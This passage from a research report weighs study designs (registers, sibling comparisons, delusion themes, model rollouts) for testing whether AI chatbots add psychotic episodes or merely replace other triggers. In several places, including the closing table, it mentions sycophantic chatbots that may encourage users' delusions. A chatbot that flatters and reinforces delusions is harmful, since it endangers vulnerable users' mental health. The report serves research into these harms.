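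General growth in chatbot use can also bias studies that compare a person's use just before an episode with their use months earlier. If almost everyone uses chatbots more each month, use will usually be heavier in the week before an episode than in a week six months earlier, even if it has no effect. Researchers can correct for this by measuring how use changed over the same dates in people who did not fall ill.

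### Registers, brothers and sisters

National health registers could follow people for decades without surveys, a big advantage because survey participants often drop out. *Living with AI Companions* lost 63% of its participants in about a year, and a quarter of those who returned had stopped using chatbots. Registers also record hospital stays, medication and compulsory treatment, so they could show whether chatbots make illness longer or more severe as well as more common. Their long follow-up would make them the best way to find out whether early episodes would have happened a few years later without chatbots.

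The registers don't record chatbot use, and asking people about it may not be good enough. Two weeks after the trial by Zhao and colleagues ended, people from the two-week group reported using AI considerably less than the others did. In the ChatGPT records that 326 people shared, however, the difference was not significant. The smaller sample may explain part of this mismatch, but the mismatch is still a good reason to use the company's logs.

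If researchers could link the logs to a register, they could compare siblings who use chatbots to different degrees. Full siblings share about half their genes and usually much of their upbringing. If chatbots add harm, the heavier user should have more episodes over the whole period. If chatbots only take the place of other triggers, both siblings should have about the same number, at least once other triggers have had time to occur.

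But siblings differ, and whatever made one of them talk to a chatbot all night may also have made that one ill. When one sibling becomes deluded about a chatbot, the other may use it less, which would exaggerate the difference between them. Only families whose siblings use chatbots differently provide any information, so the study would need even more people than the earlier calculation suggests.

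Linking private conversations to medical records would also require strict safeguards. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* proposes that clinicians report suspected cases and ask patients for permission to link their transcripts to later admissions, medication changes and self-harm. It suggests protections such as collecting as little data as possible, storing names separately and allowing access only in secure research systems. To compare rates, researchers might need only the dates and lengths of conversations and the model used, not the text.

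### What delusions would be about

Another test would use the content of delusions. No source seems to propose it, but it follows from the definition of substitution. If chatbots only replace other triggers and those episodes take on AI themes, every additional episode with an AI theme should mean one fewer episode without such a theme. If chatbots add episodes, those without AI themes should fall by less, or not at all:

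share replaced = (fall in episodes without AI themes) ÷ (rise in episodes with AI themes)

A result of 1 would support pure substitution, and 0 would mean that all the AI-themed episodes were extra. In the Central Denmark Region, 372 new psychotic disorders are expected each year. If 37 cases a year came to have AI themes, there should be about 335 others under substitution and 372 if the AI-themed cases were extra. That gap is no larger than the yearly variation due to chance, so one year of data could not distinguish the two explanations. Over five years, the predictions would differ by about 185 cases and chance would account for about 85, provided nothing else changed the number of cases.

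The last condition is hard to meet over five years. Researchers would also need to count everyone who sought help, not just those admitted. A ward that is always full admits the same number of patients each year, so a rise in AI-themed cases would mean fewer admissions for other cases, which would look like substitution.

An AI theme is also a poor guide to whether a chatbot was involved, because people can pick up ideas about AI from the news. Bergson and colleagues found as many patients who had AI-themed delusions but no recorded chatbot use as patients whose psychosis a chatbot had apparently worsened. A chatbot could also encourage a delusion that has nothing to do with AI. Morrin and colleagues found clear signs of delusions in 102 reports. Only 47 of these involved a belief that the AI was conscious, although some of the others may have had different AI themes. If chatbots caused many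 episodes about religion or scientific discoveries, the number of episodes without AI themes could rise, and the formula would give a result below zero.

Researchers could reduce this problem by recording chatbot use and the content of the delusion separately. The test is cheap because it uses notes that hospitals already have, but it would be more useful as a check on a larger study than by itself.

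### Who has the data

UCSF and Stanford University planned to begin a study in 2026 that compares patients' chat logs with their psychiatric history and treatment records. Sarma hopes it will reveal patterns that predict a crisis, which companies could use to restrict access or alert parents. The study may show whether heavy use tends to come before symptoms or after. But if it includes only patients, it cannot show how often the same patterns occur in people who stay well.

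Stanford's SPIRALS project invites people who have had a harmful experience with a chatbot to describe it and, optionally, share the transcript. Like the logs of the 19 users, these accounts cannot show how common such experiences are. Morrin and colleagues, whose 185 reports have the same limitation, call for studies that follow people over time and record which model they used and when it changed.

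Companies hold the records that would make such studies much larger. They have published percentages, automated analyses of conversations and some trial results, but none of the company studies described here linked users' conversations to their medical records. Volunteers can provide some of the missing data. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, about three-quarters of the people who answered the follow-up survey agreed to share their usage data. Donations on that scale could support a study of sleep, loneliness or relapse, but they could not provide 6.2 million person-years of data. People who are becoming paranoid may also be the least willing to share.

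| Design | If chatbots only replace other triggers | If chatbots add harm | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial of agreeable chatbot, cautious chatbot, web search or human | Similar symptoms in every group by the end of the period | More symptoms with the agreeable chatbot than with web search | Too small for new illness; people switch chatbots; safeguards prevent episodes |
| Release of a less agreeable model in random order | Same number of episodes in early and late groups | Fewer episodes among those who get it early | Compares only chatbots; ends when everyone has the new model |
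| Bans, updates and outages | No lasting change in the total | Fewer episodes after a harmful chatbot goes, more after it becomes sycophantic | Short or small changes; people get round bans; distress at losing the chatbot |
| Same person's heavy and light weeks | Any rise after heavy weeks is followed by an equal dip | A rise with no equal dip | Early illness can increase use; the dip is hard to detect |
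| Registers with usage data and sibling comparisons | Similar long-run rates in heavier- and lighter-using siblings | Higher rates in the heavier user | Siblings differ in other ways; companies hold the usage data |
| Content of delusions | Episodes without AI themes fall as AI-themed ones rise | Episodes without AI themes fall by less, or not at all | Other trends affect the total; an AI theme does not prove chatbot use |
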